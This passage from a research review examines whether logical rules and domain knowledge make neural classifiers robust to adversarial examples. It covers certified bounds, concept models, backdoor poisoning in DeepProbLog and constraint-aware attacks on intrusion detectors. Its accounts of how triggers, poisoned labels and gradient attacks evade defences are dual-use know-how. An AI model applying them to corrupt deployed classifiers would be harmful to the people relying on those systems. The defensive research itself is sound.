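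The rules raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 43.1% to 71.8% against changes of up to 8 levels. Adversarial training alone also reached 71.8%, but with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Its result is stronger evidence, because the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network but attacked only one of the 19 networks in KEMLP. When the attacker imitated the whole system, adversarial training alone scored 87.1%, compared with 76.2% for the ordinary network with rules.

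The rules had a clearer advantage against kinds of attack the networks had not seen in training. An attack that exploits the distortions of JPEG compression reduced the ordinary network to 27.0% and the adversarially trained one to 26.2%. With rules, they scored 63.4% and 68.7%. The gains were similar against artificial fog, snow and stretching. A designer who doesn't know which attack to expect may care more about these gains than about the result for one particular budget.

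Nobody attacked the whole system with full knowledge of it. Gürel and colleagues explain that some parts, such as GrabCut, are not differentiable, so the usual white-box attack cannot compute how to change the image. Adaptive attackers have got around this obstacle in other defences and could try the same here. The tests with an imitation network show that the improvement does not come only from blocking the attacker's calculations, but an attack on an imitation is usually weaker than one on the real system.

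Another reason for caution is that the researchers tried 11 settings for the share of flipped training examples and reported the best one for each group of tests. The best setting was 0.8 for the white-box attacks on the main classifier, 0.4 for the stickers and 0.2 for the attacks through substitute networks. A defender has to choose one setting before the attack. They report that the rules still gave consistent gains with the setting fixed at 0.5.

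### Proving that the combined answer will hold

A proof can replace the assumption that detectors fail independently. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2022), Yang, Zhao and colleagues set out to certify a system of detectors joined by a Markov logic network. They first bound how far an attacker can move each detector's output, then calculate how far those movements together can shift the final answer.

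A small example shows how the second step works. Let p be the main classifier's confidence in "stop" and q the octagon detector's confidence in "octagon". With the two rules "stop implies octagon" and "octagon implies stop", each of weight 2, the Markov logic network gives the odds of a stop sign as

p/(1 − p) × (e²q + 1 − q) / (e²(1 − q) + q).

Suppose that p = 0.9 and q = 0.99 for an unaltered stop sign, so the combined probability of "stop" is about 0.98, and that both numbers come from randomised smoothing with noise of σ = 0.5. Then no change of ℓ2 length 0.25 can push p below 0.78 or q below 0.97. The combined probability rises with both p and q, so even if both fell to these limits, it would still be about 0.95.

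The main classifier alone would be guaranteed to keep its answer for perturbations up to length 0.64. The rules extend this guarantee to about 0.86. The calculation does not require independence, because it assumes that the attacker moves both outputs in the worst direction at the same time.

In the same example, if the octagon detector is only as robust as the main classifier, with q = 0.9, the guarantee stays at 0.64. At that distance the attacker can bring both confidences down to one half, so neither gives the rules a confident prediction to use. In this worst-case analysis, a second detector extends the guarantee only if it is harder to fool than the first. That is a stricter requirement than in KEMLP's bound, where many mediocre detectors are enough.

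The worst combination of detector outputs is easy to identify with two detectors but harder with many rules, because raising one detector's output may support the answer through one rule and undermine it through another. An exact calculation must also add up a score for every combination of true and false statements, and each new statement doubles the number of combinations. Yang and colleagues prove that certifying a Markov logic network is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. No efficient method is known for such problems.

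A looser bound can be easier to compute. The probability of "stop" is the total score of all combinations that include "stop" divided by the total score of all combinations. One can find the smallest possible numerator and the largest possible denominator separately, even though no single attack could produce both. In the example, this lowers the guaranteed probability from 0.95 to 0.79, which is still enough to guarantee that the answer will be "stop".

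Yang and colleagues derived the first certified bound for Markov logic networks by analysing different cases separately. Their code, published as *Sensing Reasoning Pipeline*, covers four image classification tasks (road signs, primates, words and handwritten digits) and one text task, extracting information from stock-market news. They report significantly better certified robustness than the best existing methods on both images and text.

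### Handling more rules

According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier systems of this type could handle only fairly small problems. They designed their system, CARE, for larger ones. For a collection of animal photographs, it uses 163 statements covering 50 species, 85 attributes such as "has a tail", and 28 broader groups such as "big cat". A set of 1,590 rules connects them. An exact calculation would involve up to 2¹⁶³ combinations, a number with 50 digits.

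CARE replaces the exact calculation with a graph convolutional network. Each statement is a point in a graph, and a line joins two statements that appear in the same rule. The network repeatedly updates each point's value using those of its neighbours, so a high confidence in "flippers" can raise the confidence in "dolphin". The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of lines, instead of doubling with each added statement as it does in the exact calculation.

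Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the graph network, with the rule weights fixed, so that its probabilities come close to those of the Markov logic network. This step also rewards the graph network for predicting the correct labels, so it can learn things that are not in the rules. The second step adjusts the rule weights while keeping the graph network fixed.

Zhang and colleagues certify the result by treating the detectors and the graph network as a single classifier and applying randomised smoothing to all of it. The guarantee therefore covers an attacker who knows every part of the system and attacks all the detectors at once. It holds even where the graph network approximates the rules badly, so it doesn't show that the answers obey the rules. Certification also takes a lot of computation, since each animal photograph requires running at least 86 large image networks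 on 10,000 noisy copies.

On the animal photographs, CARE gave a certified correct answer for 61.8% of the test images against changes of ℓ2 length 2.0, compared with 36.0% for the best earlier method. On road signs, against changes of length 0.4, CARE reached 84.4% and the best earlier method 83.3%, a difference of about five images out of 486.

*COLEP* (2024) returns to exact calculation, using probabilistic circuits, which arrange the sums and products so that a computer can evaluate them efficiently. It also uses a method called conformal prediction to output a set of labels instead of one. The designer chooses how often the set should contain the correct label, say 90% of the time, and uses a separate collection of labelled examples to set the threshold for including a label.

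The usual guarantee requires new images to resemble those examples statistically, and an attack breaks that condition. Suppose a label needs a probability of at least 0.15 to enter the prediction set, and an attack lowers the probability of the correct label, "stop", from 0.20 to 0.08. An ordinary prediction set would leave "stop" out. If the system can prove that the label's probability might have been as high as 0.20 before the attack, it can include "stop", but it may also include wrong labels.

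The main theoretical result of *COLEP* is a guarantee of this kind for the whole system, including both detectors and rules, against changes of limited ℓ2 length. A further version accounts for the limited number of labelled examples used to set the threshold. A doctor or an engineer who can check a short list of possibilities may find such a set more useful than a single answer or a rejected image.

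### Logic, extra models and extra labels

CARE has more networks than an ordinary classifier, and they are trained on attribute labels that an ordinary classifier doesn't use. Either difference could improve robustness without any logic. Zhang and colleagues ran several comparisons that help to separate these effects. In the table, "more models" is a group of six networks that all learn the main task, and "extra labels" is one network that learns to predict both the attributes and the main label. "Best without rules" is the highest score of any method other than CARE in their main comparison. The figures are percentages of test inputs with a certified correct answer.

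| Task and size of change | Ordinary smoothing | More models | Extra labels | Best without rules | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, ℓ2 length 2.0 | 22.8 | 26.8 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 61.8 |
| Words, ℓ2 length 0.5 | 8.0 | 16.6 | 11.8 | 24.8 | 73.6 |
| Road signs, ℓ2 length 0.4 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| PDF malware, 7 features | 15.1 | 22.6 | 53.8 | 53.8 | 54.5 |

In the malware test, CARE must tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones when an attacker may change up to seven of 3,514 features. Zhang and colleagues highlight an improvement from 22.6% to 54.5%, but the network with extra labels reached 53.8% without rules. This comparison matters because it shows that the rules and the rest of CARE added less than one percentage point, or about four files out of 615.

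Adding more models of the same kind also helped little on the animal photographs. In a separate test with changes of length 1.0, going from three networks to 30 raised certified accuracy only from 46.4% to 48.2%. Adding attribute detectors to CARE had a much larger effect. With a main classifier trained in the ordinary way and changes of length 2.0, CARE's certified accuracy rose from 29.2% with ten auxiliary detectors to 49.0% with 50 and 61.0% with all of them. But each new detector came with its own labels and rules, so this test can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the rules.

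Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the logical rules. Zhang and colleagues kept the main classifier and all the detectors but replaced the graph network with a linear classifier, which learns how much weight to give each output. On the animal photographs, this version's certified accuracy for changes of length 2.0 was at most 36.4%, compared with 61.8% for CARE. They conclude that the reasoning step is necessary.

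The 25-point difference may not come entirely from logic. On unattacked images at the highest level of smoothing noise, the linear classifier was right about 52% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the main classifier alone. A linear classifier could match the main classifier by ignoring every other input, so this one was probably badly trained. One set of its results is also identical to that of the network with extra labels, which may be a copying error.

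The graph network is also a more powerful model than a linear classifier and learns from the correct labels, so it might have done well with any reasonable set of connections between attributes and animals. Running the same network with scrambled rules would test this better, but the published comparisons don't include that run.

The word task is the most convincing example of useful knowledge, because its rules add a great deal of redundancy. Each image shows one of 50 known five-letter words against a cluttered background. Any three letters and their positions are enough to identify the word, so the system can misread two letters and still get it right. With smoothing noise and no attack, the main classifier, which tries to recognise the whole word at once, was correct on 42.0% of the images, while CARE was correct on 97.2%. Much of CARE's advantage under attack therefore comes from being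 better at the task even without an attack. On road signs, the best method without rules already scored 99.4% on unaltered images, which left much less room for improvement.

But the lack of room for improvement does not fully explain the road-sign results. For changes of length 1.2, the best method without rules had a certified accuracy of only 51.6%, and CARE reached 51.9%. KEMLP showed large gains on the same types of sign, although the two studies measure robustness differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. The results probably differ partly because CARE's guarantee has to cover attacks on the detectors too, whereas the strongest attacks on KEMLP did not target them.

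CARE's tests support this explanation. When an attacker changed each pixel of a road sign by up to 8 levels to fool only the main classifier, CARE scored 68.7%, against 47.3% for ordinary smoothing. A group of six networks without rules scored 65.6%, so most of the improvement in that test did not require the rules.

### Attacks on several detectors at once

Zhang and colleagues give some evidence that fooling one detector usually leaves most of the others unaffected. They attacked 12 of the networks for animal photographs in turn and tested each one's altered images on the rest. Only a few made mistakes. In one case, an attack made the main classifier label a dolphin as a panda and also fooled the detectors for spots and paws. The detectors for flippers, water, swimming and tough skin still worked, and CARE corrected the label to "dolphin".

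This shows that attacks on one detector don't spread easily to others, but an attacker who knows about the rules would aim at several. A test on the word images used an attack designed to make the main classifier and all five letter detectors fail together. For changes of length 1.2, the versions of CARE with low and medium smoothing noise were about 80% accurate when the attacker targeted only the main classifier, and between 53% and 59% accurate under the joint attack. That is still far better than the main classifier on its own, which was at most 3.6% accurate when the attacker targeted only it.

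Even this attack was not fully adaptive, because it was designed to make each network wrong but not to find wrong letters that together spell another of the 50 known words, which the rules would accept. For the version of CARE with the most smoothing noise, accuracy under the attack on all the networks was 46%, while the proof guarantees only 16%. A stronger attack or a better proof could narrow this gap.

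## Attributes and symbolic programs between image and answer

In KEMLP and CARE, a main classifier proposes an answer from the whole image, and detectors and rules can correct it. In a concept bottleneck model, a network instead predicts named concepts, such as a sign's colour and shape, and a separate stage works out the answer from those concepts alone. That stage may be a simple formula, a table of probabilities or a logic program. An attacker who alters the image can therefore change the answer only by changing the predicted concepts. Whether this makes an attack harder depends on how the final stage handles a wrong concept.

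### How a correct rule can spread an error

*Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2019) gives a small example of a true rule that makes an attack worse. A model has to read two handwritten digits, each from 1 to 4, and is given the rule that they add up to 5. The images show a 1 and a 4. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 1 and 0.1 of being a 2. The second image is hard to read, so each of the four digits gets about 0.25, with 4 very slightly ahead.

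The rule allows only four pairs: 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 3 and 2, and 4 and 1. For each allowed pair, the model multiplies the two probabilities, then divides the result by the sum of these products. This gives the pair "1 and 4" a probability of about 0.9. Without the rule, this pair would still be the most likely, but its probability would be only 0.23.

Suppose an attacker alters the first image so that 2 gets a probability of 0.9 and 1 gets 0.1. Without the rule, the model outputs "2 and 4", which has one error. The rule forbids that pair, so the model with the rule outputs "2 and 3", again with a probability of about 0.9. Both digits are now wrong, even though the attacker changed only the first image.

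Enforcing the rule also makes the attack harder to notice. A consistency check like that of Melacci and colleagues would reject "2 and 4", but a model that enforces the rule replaces the contradiction with a consistent wrong answer, and its confidence is as high as before the attack.

The damage depends on the second image being hard to read. Suppose the network gave that image a probability of 0.97 of being a 4 and 0.01 for each other digit. After the same attack, "1 and 4" would have a weight of 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097 and "2 and 3" a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so the rule would correct the attacked digit. But the attacker can respond by making the network more confident in the wrong digit. Once the first image's probability of being a 2 is more than 97 times its probability of being a 1, "2 and 3" has the larger weight again.

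Teso concludes that designers have to make the whole system robust, including every network in it. He also warns that an attacker who knows the rules may be able to use them to corrupt a chosen output with a very small change.

### Whether a concept layer helps by itself

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) set out to reconcile earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about concept bottleneck models. Rasheed and colleagues had found that these models withstood weak and moderate attacks better than ordinary networks. Sinha and colleagues had found that the models' concepts were easy to disturb and gave attackers an extra target.

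To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues used an image generator with adjustable concepts. They could either shift the generator's internal code slightly, which changes the picture continuously, or switch named attributes on and off before the generator drew the picture. They then compared an ordinary network with a concept model built on the same network. One set of tests used pictures of birds from 200 species and a generator with 15 adjustable concepts.

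Under random changes of either kind, the concept model changed its answer more often than the ordinary network, but the difference was statistically significant only for five switched attributes. When the researchers searched for the most damaging change, the concept model was more robust to changes in the internal code but less robust to changes in the attributes.

Part of that second weakness may be reasonable behavior, since a bird with five of its 15 attributes switched may look like another species. Zhang and colleagues count every change of answer as instability. They also used only pictures from a generator, and they point out that their tests do not replace ordinary attacks on pixels.

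By contrast, *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) found standard concept bottleneck models highly vulnerable to attacks on their concepts, though penalising unstable concepts during training made the models much more robust with little loss of accuracy. Neither study suggests that naming the intermediate values is a defence in itself.

### Classes as groups of attribute combinations

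Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, change the final stage so that it can tolerate some wrong attributes. They start from an existing design, the neural probabilistic circuit. One part of it, the recogniser, gives a probability for each possible value of each attribute, such as red or blue for colour. The other part, a probabilistic circuit, learns which attributes go with which classes and can quickly calculate the probability of a class for any combination of attributes. The system combines them as

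P(y | x) = Σ over a of P(a₁ | x) · … · P(a_K | x) · P(y | a),

where x is the image, y a class and a = (a₁, …, a_K) a combination of attribute values.

Chen and Zhao prove that an attack can shift the final probabilities by no more than the sum of its shifts in the probabilities of the individual attributes. If an attacker can shift each of three attributes by at most 0.1, the answer can shift by at most 0.3. The circuit therefore adds no weakness of its own. Unlike Teso's hard constraint, it also cannot let an error in one attribute change the reading of another. But the bound guarantees no protection for the answer if the attacker can completely change even one attribute.

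Their robust neural probabilistic circuit adds protection through redundancy. It uses the same two trained parts and changes only how they combine. Each class is a set of the attribute combinations that commonly occur with it in the training data. The Hamming distance between two combinations is the number of attributes on which they differ. If d is the smallest Hamming distance between combinations from different classes, the radius is

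r = floor((d − 1)/2),

where "floor" means rounding down. With d = 3 the radius is 1, and with d = 5 it is 2. Error-correcting codes use the same formula: if no more than r attributes are wrong, the combination is still closer to the correct class than to any other.

The neighbourhood of a class contains its own combinations and all uncommon ones within distance r of them. The system adds up the probability that the recogniser gives to each neighbourhood, and treats all of it as support for the class at its centre. Written out, the score for class y is

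Σ over classes c of P(a is in the neighbourhood of c | x) · Σ over a in c of P(y | a).

Chen and Zhao give the example of a no-entry sign with the attributes red, circle and slash. Suppose the only other class is a blue square with an arrow, so d = 3 and r = 1. An attacker changes the image so that the recogniser gives blue 0.9 and red 0.1, while circle and slash stay at 0.95. A blue circle with a slash then has most of the probability, 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81, and the correct combination has only 0.09.

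The original circuit has to estimate the class of a blue circle with a slash. No such sign occurs in the training data, so the estimate may be poor. If the circuit gives "no entry" a probability of only 0.2 for this combination, the total probability of "no entry" is about 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.81 ≈ 0.25, and the system misclassifies the sign.

A blue circle with a slash differs from the no-entry sign in one attribute and from the other sign in two, so the robust version counts its probability of 0.81 towards "no entry". With the other nearby combinations, the neighbourhood of the no-entry sign has a probability of about 0.91.

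The protection holds only within the radius. If the attacker also makes the recogniser assign "square" a probability of 0.9, the probability in the no-entry sign's neighbourhood falls to 0.18 and the probability in the other sign's rises to 0.82, so the system favours the wrong class.

### Results on digits, faces and road signs

In the most successful test, each image showed five handwritten digits and the task was to add them. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and tried to make the recogniser misread one chosen digit. The original circuit's accuracy fell below 40%, while the robust version's stayed above 80%. Both were more than 99% accurate on unaltered images.

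This is a large improvement, but the task suited the method unusually well. The images contained only ten sequences, such as 63746 and 09531, and Chen and Zhao chose them so that any two differed in all five positions. Each digit in a given position therefore occurs in only one sequence, so one correctly read digit is enough to work out the sum. In ordinary addition, changing one digit always changes the sum, so d is 1 and the radius is 0.

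The experiments confirm that the radius matters. On five-digit images, where r = 2, the robust circuit was up to 37 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative when the attacker targeted two digits. Its lead tended to shrink when the attacker targeted more digits than the radius covers.

Chen and Zhao also tried setting r by hand. At r = 5, every neighbourhood contained every possible sequence, so the image no longer affected the answer. The system always gave the same sum, 26, which is correct for three of the ten sequences, so accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack.

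On artificial face images with eight attributes, the robust and original circuits performed almost equally well. They also performed similarly on road signs, where their lead over other concept models disappeared as the perturbation budget grew. In the road sign images, attacking one attribute also disturbed others. For example, every diamond-shaped sign in this collection was white, so the part of the recogniser that identifies white may have learned to look for diamonds. An attack on the shape could then make both the shape and colour predictions wrong, which exceeds the number of errors allowed when r = 1.

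To weaken these links, Chen and Zhao trained the recogniser on images in which an attack had targeted a randomly chosen attribute. Attacks on one attribute then did less damage to the others, and both circuits became more robust than the other concept models at every budget tested. Only the circuits seem to have received this extra training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the final advantage comes from the circuits themselves.

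Chen and Zhao had to create distance between classes in the road-sign task as well. In the original collection, d is 1 and r is 0, since two speed-limit signs may differ only in their number. They merged 29 types of sign into four classes, which raised d to 3. All eight speed limits became one class, so confusing 30 with 80 does not count as an error, although it would be unacceptable in a car.

More attributes could increase the distance without merging classes, but people would have to choose and label them. Chen and Zhao also suggest repeating existing attributes. This nominally raises d, but if the copies come from the same prediction, an attacker who changes that prediction changes every copy.

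Like the joint attack on CARE, these attacks tried only to make the attributes wrong. An attack that tried to move the combination of attributes into another class's neighbourhood might succeed with a smaller change.

### Parts of objects in ordinary photographs

Part-based models apply a similar idea to ordinary photographs, where nobody has arranged the distances between classes. Their concepts are visible parts, such as a cat's head and tail. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes a model that divides an image into parts, then uses human knowledge of objects to judge the result for each category.

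*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's judging step is not differentiable, so standard attacks may have made the model look more robust than it is. Researchers had also tested such models only on small collections. To make a larger test possible, 50 annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts in photographs. The collection covers 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and a network trained on it labelled the remaining images automatically.

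Li and colleagues had the network predict the parts as an additional task during adversarial training, then discarded those predictions when the network was in use. Robust accuracy rose from 38.1% to 39.1% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels, and from 21.6% to 24.3% under ℓ2 attacks, which the training had not included. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 67.1% to 67.8%.

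A version that had to derive its answer from the predicted parts reached 38.7%, with more than twice as many parameters. Labelled parts therefore helped a little, but deriving the answer from the predicted parts did not help further. Almost all of the robustness came from adversarial training, which requires no knowledge of parts.

### Backdoors in a model with a logic program

A logic program can rule out some wrong answers because it cannot derive them. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps against backdoors. The tests used DeepProbLog, in which a neural network supplies the probabilities of basic facts and a logic program computes the probability of each answer.

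The researchers compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network on four tasks. Both used the same encoder, the part that turns an image into a representation, and the same data and training settings. After the encoder, the ordinary network had a learned final layer, while DeepProbLog predicted concepts and passed them to the program. In the arithmetic tasks, the model received an image of one handwritten digit and a second digit as plain data, and had to add or multiply them. In a clothing task, it had to identify an item compatible with a second, named item. In a driving task, it predicted 21 concepts from a street scene and derived which actions the car should take.

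The attacker supplied 10% of the training data. In those examples, they added a trigger, such as a small patch, to the image and replaced the correct answer with a chosen target. The attacker could not change the program, the training procedure or the second digit. After training, the backdoor succeeded if adding the trigger to a new image changed a correct answer to the target.

Corallo and colleagues define a target's reachability as the largest share of cases in which any single reading of the image would produce it. If z is the concept read from the image, c is the information supplied separately and K is the program, then

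R(target) = max over z of Pr over c [ K(z, c) = target ].

An attacker may want every triggered addition to give 13. If the trigger makes the network read the first digit as 9, the sum is 13 only when the second digit is 4. Whatever digit the attacker chooses, the attack works in only about one case in ten. In multiplication, a trigger that makes the network read 0 always gives a product of 0, so that target has a reachability of 100%. A target of 13 has a reachability of zero because no two single digits multiply to 13.

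The table compares these limits with the results for the patch trigger. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Target | Reachability | Success against ordinary network | Success against DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13 | 10.5 | 99.9 | 10.1 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0 | 59.9 | 0 |
| Clothing | Bag | 81.2 | 99.9 | 81.6 |
| Clothing | T-shirt | 60.5 | 99.4 | 58.8 |
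| Driving | Forward | 100 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Driving | Forward and stop together | 0 | 99.7 | 0 |

The measured rates follow reachability closely. The rate for bags is slightly above the supposed limit, probably because the two figures average over runs in different ways. When Corallo and colleagues also averaged over four kinds of trigger, attacks on DeepProbLog succeeded 8.4% of the time for addition to 13, 76.6% for multiplication to 0 and 0% for multiplication to 13. The average for multiplication to 0 is lower than in the table mainly because one trigger, hidden in the image's frequencies, usually failed on arithmetic even against the ordinary network.

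The encoder itself was no more resistant. Corallo and colleagues found that triggered images formed their own cluster in its representations even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. The program only prevented the resulting concept from producing certain answers, so the same encoder might be dangerous if reused with a different program.

The driving results show the practical limit of this protection. The program blocked simultaneous "forward" and "stop" commands, which a car could not follow anyway. It did almost nothing to prevent "forward" commands in scenes where the car should have done something else, because going forward is logical if the network classifies the road as clear.

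The protection comes partly from the second digit, which the attacker cannot change. The driving model, by contrast, takes all its concepts from the attacked image, so an attacker can produce any combination of actions the rules allow. Rules contain an attack most effectively when they connect the attacked input to trustworthy information.

Even then, the limit on which answers an attacker can reach assumes one trigger with one effect. An attacker could plant several triggers, each making the network read a different digit, and choose one after seeing the second digit. If that digit is 4, the trigger for 9 gives a sum of 13. This would work whenever the second digit is 4 or more. A product of 13 would remain impossible.

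### Attackers who accept any wrong answer

Corallo and colleagues tested an attack meant only to cause errors, with no particular target, by replacing each poisoned label with the next one in order. With the patch trigger, the attack on addition changed 92.6% of DeepProbLog's correct answers, compared with 98.4% for the ordinary network. In the driving task, it changed 95.7% for DeepProbLog and 94.6% for the ordinary network, so the program gave no protection. In the clothing task, the program reduced the attack's success from 99.7% to 78.3%.

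The addition program didn't help because the attacker's false labels are still consistent with arithmetic. If the correct sum is 3 + 4 = 7 and the poisoned label is 8, the network can satisfy both the label and the program by classifying the 3 as a 4. It can learn the same shift for nearly every digit.

Multiplication was different because raising the answer by one often gives a number that is not the product of any two digits. For example, 3 × 4 = 12 becomes 13. The patch attack succeeded 79.8% of the time against the ordinary network and 51.6% against DeepProbLog. With a trigger that slightly warps the image, the rates were 83.3% and 0.6%. A better attacker would probably avoid this obstacle by choosing labels that match a false digit, such as the product obtained by reading every triggered image as a 7.

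Corallo and colleagues also note that the attacker in their tests could poison only one image in each problem and only the final labels. An attacker who could also poison the concept labels, or several images at once, might more easily produce false answers that satisfy the program.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Even without an attacker, a model can satisfy every rule and still predict the wrong concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. It can arise when people label only the answers and the model must infer the concepts.

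Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate this with a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the training data record only whether the car should stop, a network could learn to report "red light" whenever it sees either one, and never report "pedestrian". The car would still stop and go correctly in every case, and each answer would follow from the rule.

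The mistake becomes dangerous if the rule changes. In the example, a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. There is a pedestrian in the road and no red light, but the network detects a red light and no pedestrian. The program applies the rule correctly to these false facts and allows the car to go.

More training on the same kind of data may not help, because the model already makes no errors on it. Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal the problem. Whether a shortcut is possible depends on the rules, the situations in the training data, the training objective and the kinds of function the network can learn. In the addition task of Corallo and colleagues, the sum and the second digit together determine the digit in the image, so few shortcuts are possible. A rule of the form "A or B" allows many more shortcuts.

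The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the answers, as CARE and the neural probabilistic circuit do. Marconato and colleagues also review remedies that require less labeling effort, such as training one network on several tasks with different rules. A network trained on both driving rules from the start cannot treat pedestrians as red lights. But they consider effective prevention without labor-intensive labeling an open problem.

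A model with a reasoning shortcut may also be easier for an attacker to mislead. In the car example, hiding the real pedestrian from the network would not break any rule.

### Proofs that include the symbolic stage

Formal verification can prove that no small change to an image will alter what the whole system concludes. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* for systems in which networks supply probabilities to logical rules. Their method turns the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications and attaches it to the networks. It then tracks the lowest and highest value each number in the combined system can take.

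One of their examples uses a network that detects red lights and cars in front, and another that chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules say that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and that it must do exactly one of the two actions. The probability that the outputs satisfy these rules is

(1 − car) × (1 − red light) × accelerate + brake.

Suppose that, over all permitted changes to an image, "car" stays between 0.7 and 0.9, "red light" between 0.5 and 0.7, "accelerate" between 0.2 and 0.4, and "brake" between 0.6 and 0.8. The lowest possible result is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 ≈ 0.61, which is above 0.5, so the system passes for that image.

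As with Markov logic networks, exact limits can take too long to calculate when there are many concepts, so Manginas and colleagues use limits that may be too wide. As a result, their method can fail to verify a safe image, but it never verifies an unsafe one.

They tested it on sums of handwritten digits, with a permitted change of 0.001 per pixel. The system was provably robust on 90.60% of two-digit problems and 76.67% of five-digit problems. Calculating the symbolic stage exactly raised the five-digit figure only to 78.31%, so the approximation made little difference there. Robustness fell with more digits because misreading any one of them changes an ordinary sum, whereas extra digits added redundancy in Chen and Zhao's system.

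The method proved 96.82% of real driving images robust when each pixel could change by up to 0.00001, 82.64% at 0.0001, 6.21% at 0.0005 and none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, while common tests of image classifiers allow 4 or 8 levels. Although the method found no proofs at 0.001, a successful attack that small may not exist. Manginas and colleagues expect that training the networks with verification in mind would allow proofs for much larger changes.

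Speed was less of a problem. Each driving image took about 0.09 seconds, while an exact verifier needed 314 seconds per image to check just the digit-reading network, without the rules.

Even a proof for larger changes would not guarantee safe driving in the driving test, because it would only show that the two networks' outputs agree with the rules. Suppose a change to the image hides a red light from the detector and also makes the other network accelerate. With "car" and "red light" near 0 and "accelerate" near 1, the formula gives a probability near 1 that the rules hold, so the system would pass the check even though the car would drive through the red light.

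## Rules about which inputs can exist

The rules in the last three sections relate a model's outputs to each other, so an attacker can evade them by making the outputs wrong but consistent. Other domain rules limit which inputs an attacker can use. An attacker can give a pixel any brightness, but a network connection, a loan application or a computer program has to obey rules that exist independently of the classifier. An altered record that breaks those rules describes something that cannot happen, so it poses no threat.

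### A connection that no network could carry

Suppose an intrusion detector classifies connections by their protocol (TCP or UDP), their packet rate, and whether they contain a SYN flag, which is used to open a TCP connection. An attacker floods a server with UDP packets, and the detector gives "malicious" a score of 0.9. A standard gradient attack treats the three features as independent, like pixels, and turns on the SYN flag because this lowers the score to 0.3. The altered record fools the detector, but no real traffic could produce it because UDP packets have no field for this flag.

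The attacker can repair the record by turning the flag off again, which brings the score back to 0.9. Changing the protocol to TCP also makes the record possible, but then the flood has to work over TCP and the detector has to misclassify the changed record too.

Attacks designed for images can produce cruder errors. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), one such attack changed a field that stores a connection's state as a category code. It produced values as high as 247,739, which don't correspond to any state. A version of the attack restricted to valid values avoided this.

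### Learning the rules from records

Experts can write such rules by hand, but Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learn them from data. They use an algorithm by Leslie Valiant that starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a real record breaks. For protocol and flag, the possible rules are "TCP or flag", "TCP or no flag", "UDP or flag" and "UDP or no flag". A UDP connection without a flag breaks the first rule, a TCP connection without a flag breaks the third, and a TCP connection with a flag breaks the fourth. Only "TCP or no flag" remains, meaning that a UDP connection never has a flag.

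When features have more than two values, the designer must decide how specific the rules can be. For example, SSH (remote login) uses TCP, NTP (clock synchronisation) uses UDP, and DNS (looking up internet addresses) can use either. The rule "TCP, or else DNS or NTP" excludes SSH over UDP by listing two services. If rules can list all but one of a feature's values, the surviving rules together accept only exact copies of the training records. Sheatsley and colleagues allowed one value per feature, which rejects the fewest records and so favours the attacker. With only these two features, that setting would miss the SSH and NTP rules, because every one-value rule rejects some ordinary connection. For example, "TCP or DNS" rejects NTP over UDP.

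The first stage of their attack alters a record with projected gradient descent, moving each numerical feature by 0.01 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second stage, which Sheatsley and colleagues call projection, a logic solver searches for a similar record that obeys the learned rules, changing at most 20% of the features. In both stages, each feature must stay within the range observed for its class, so an attacker cannot disguise a flooding attack by sending packets too slowly to flood the target.

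They gave the attack full access to the models and tested it on network connections from the NSL-KDD collection (11 features) and on web pages, half of them phishing pages (10 features). Without an attack, the models were about 70% accurate on the network connections and 94% on the web pages. Up to 82% of the records altered by gradient descent broke the learned rules, and after more than ten steps at least 60% broke them in both collections. On the web pages, projection restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy.

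### Fewer valid attacks or a more robust model

Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that "constrained domains are inherently more robust against adversarial examples". The 82% figure supports a narrower claim, that many altered records are impossible. Whether the model is robust depends on the share of records x, with correct label y, for which

f(x + δ) = y for every δ in B such that x + δ obeys the rules.

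This share cannot be lower than ordinary robust accuracy, but it may be no higher. It cannot be lower because the rules only take options away from the attacker. It may be no higher because the attacker may be able to replace impossible records with valid ones. For example, if 82 of 100 successful attacks use impossible records, discarding them leaves 18, but the attacker may find valid replacements for the 82.

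The projection experiment's search for replacements is not thorough, because the solver repairs records that break the rules without checking whether the repaired records still fool the model. The experiment also counts a record as correctly classified if the solver cannot repair it, so the restored accuracy includes the solver's failures. The solver failed on about 40% of the web pages altered by gradient descent.

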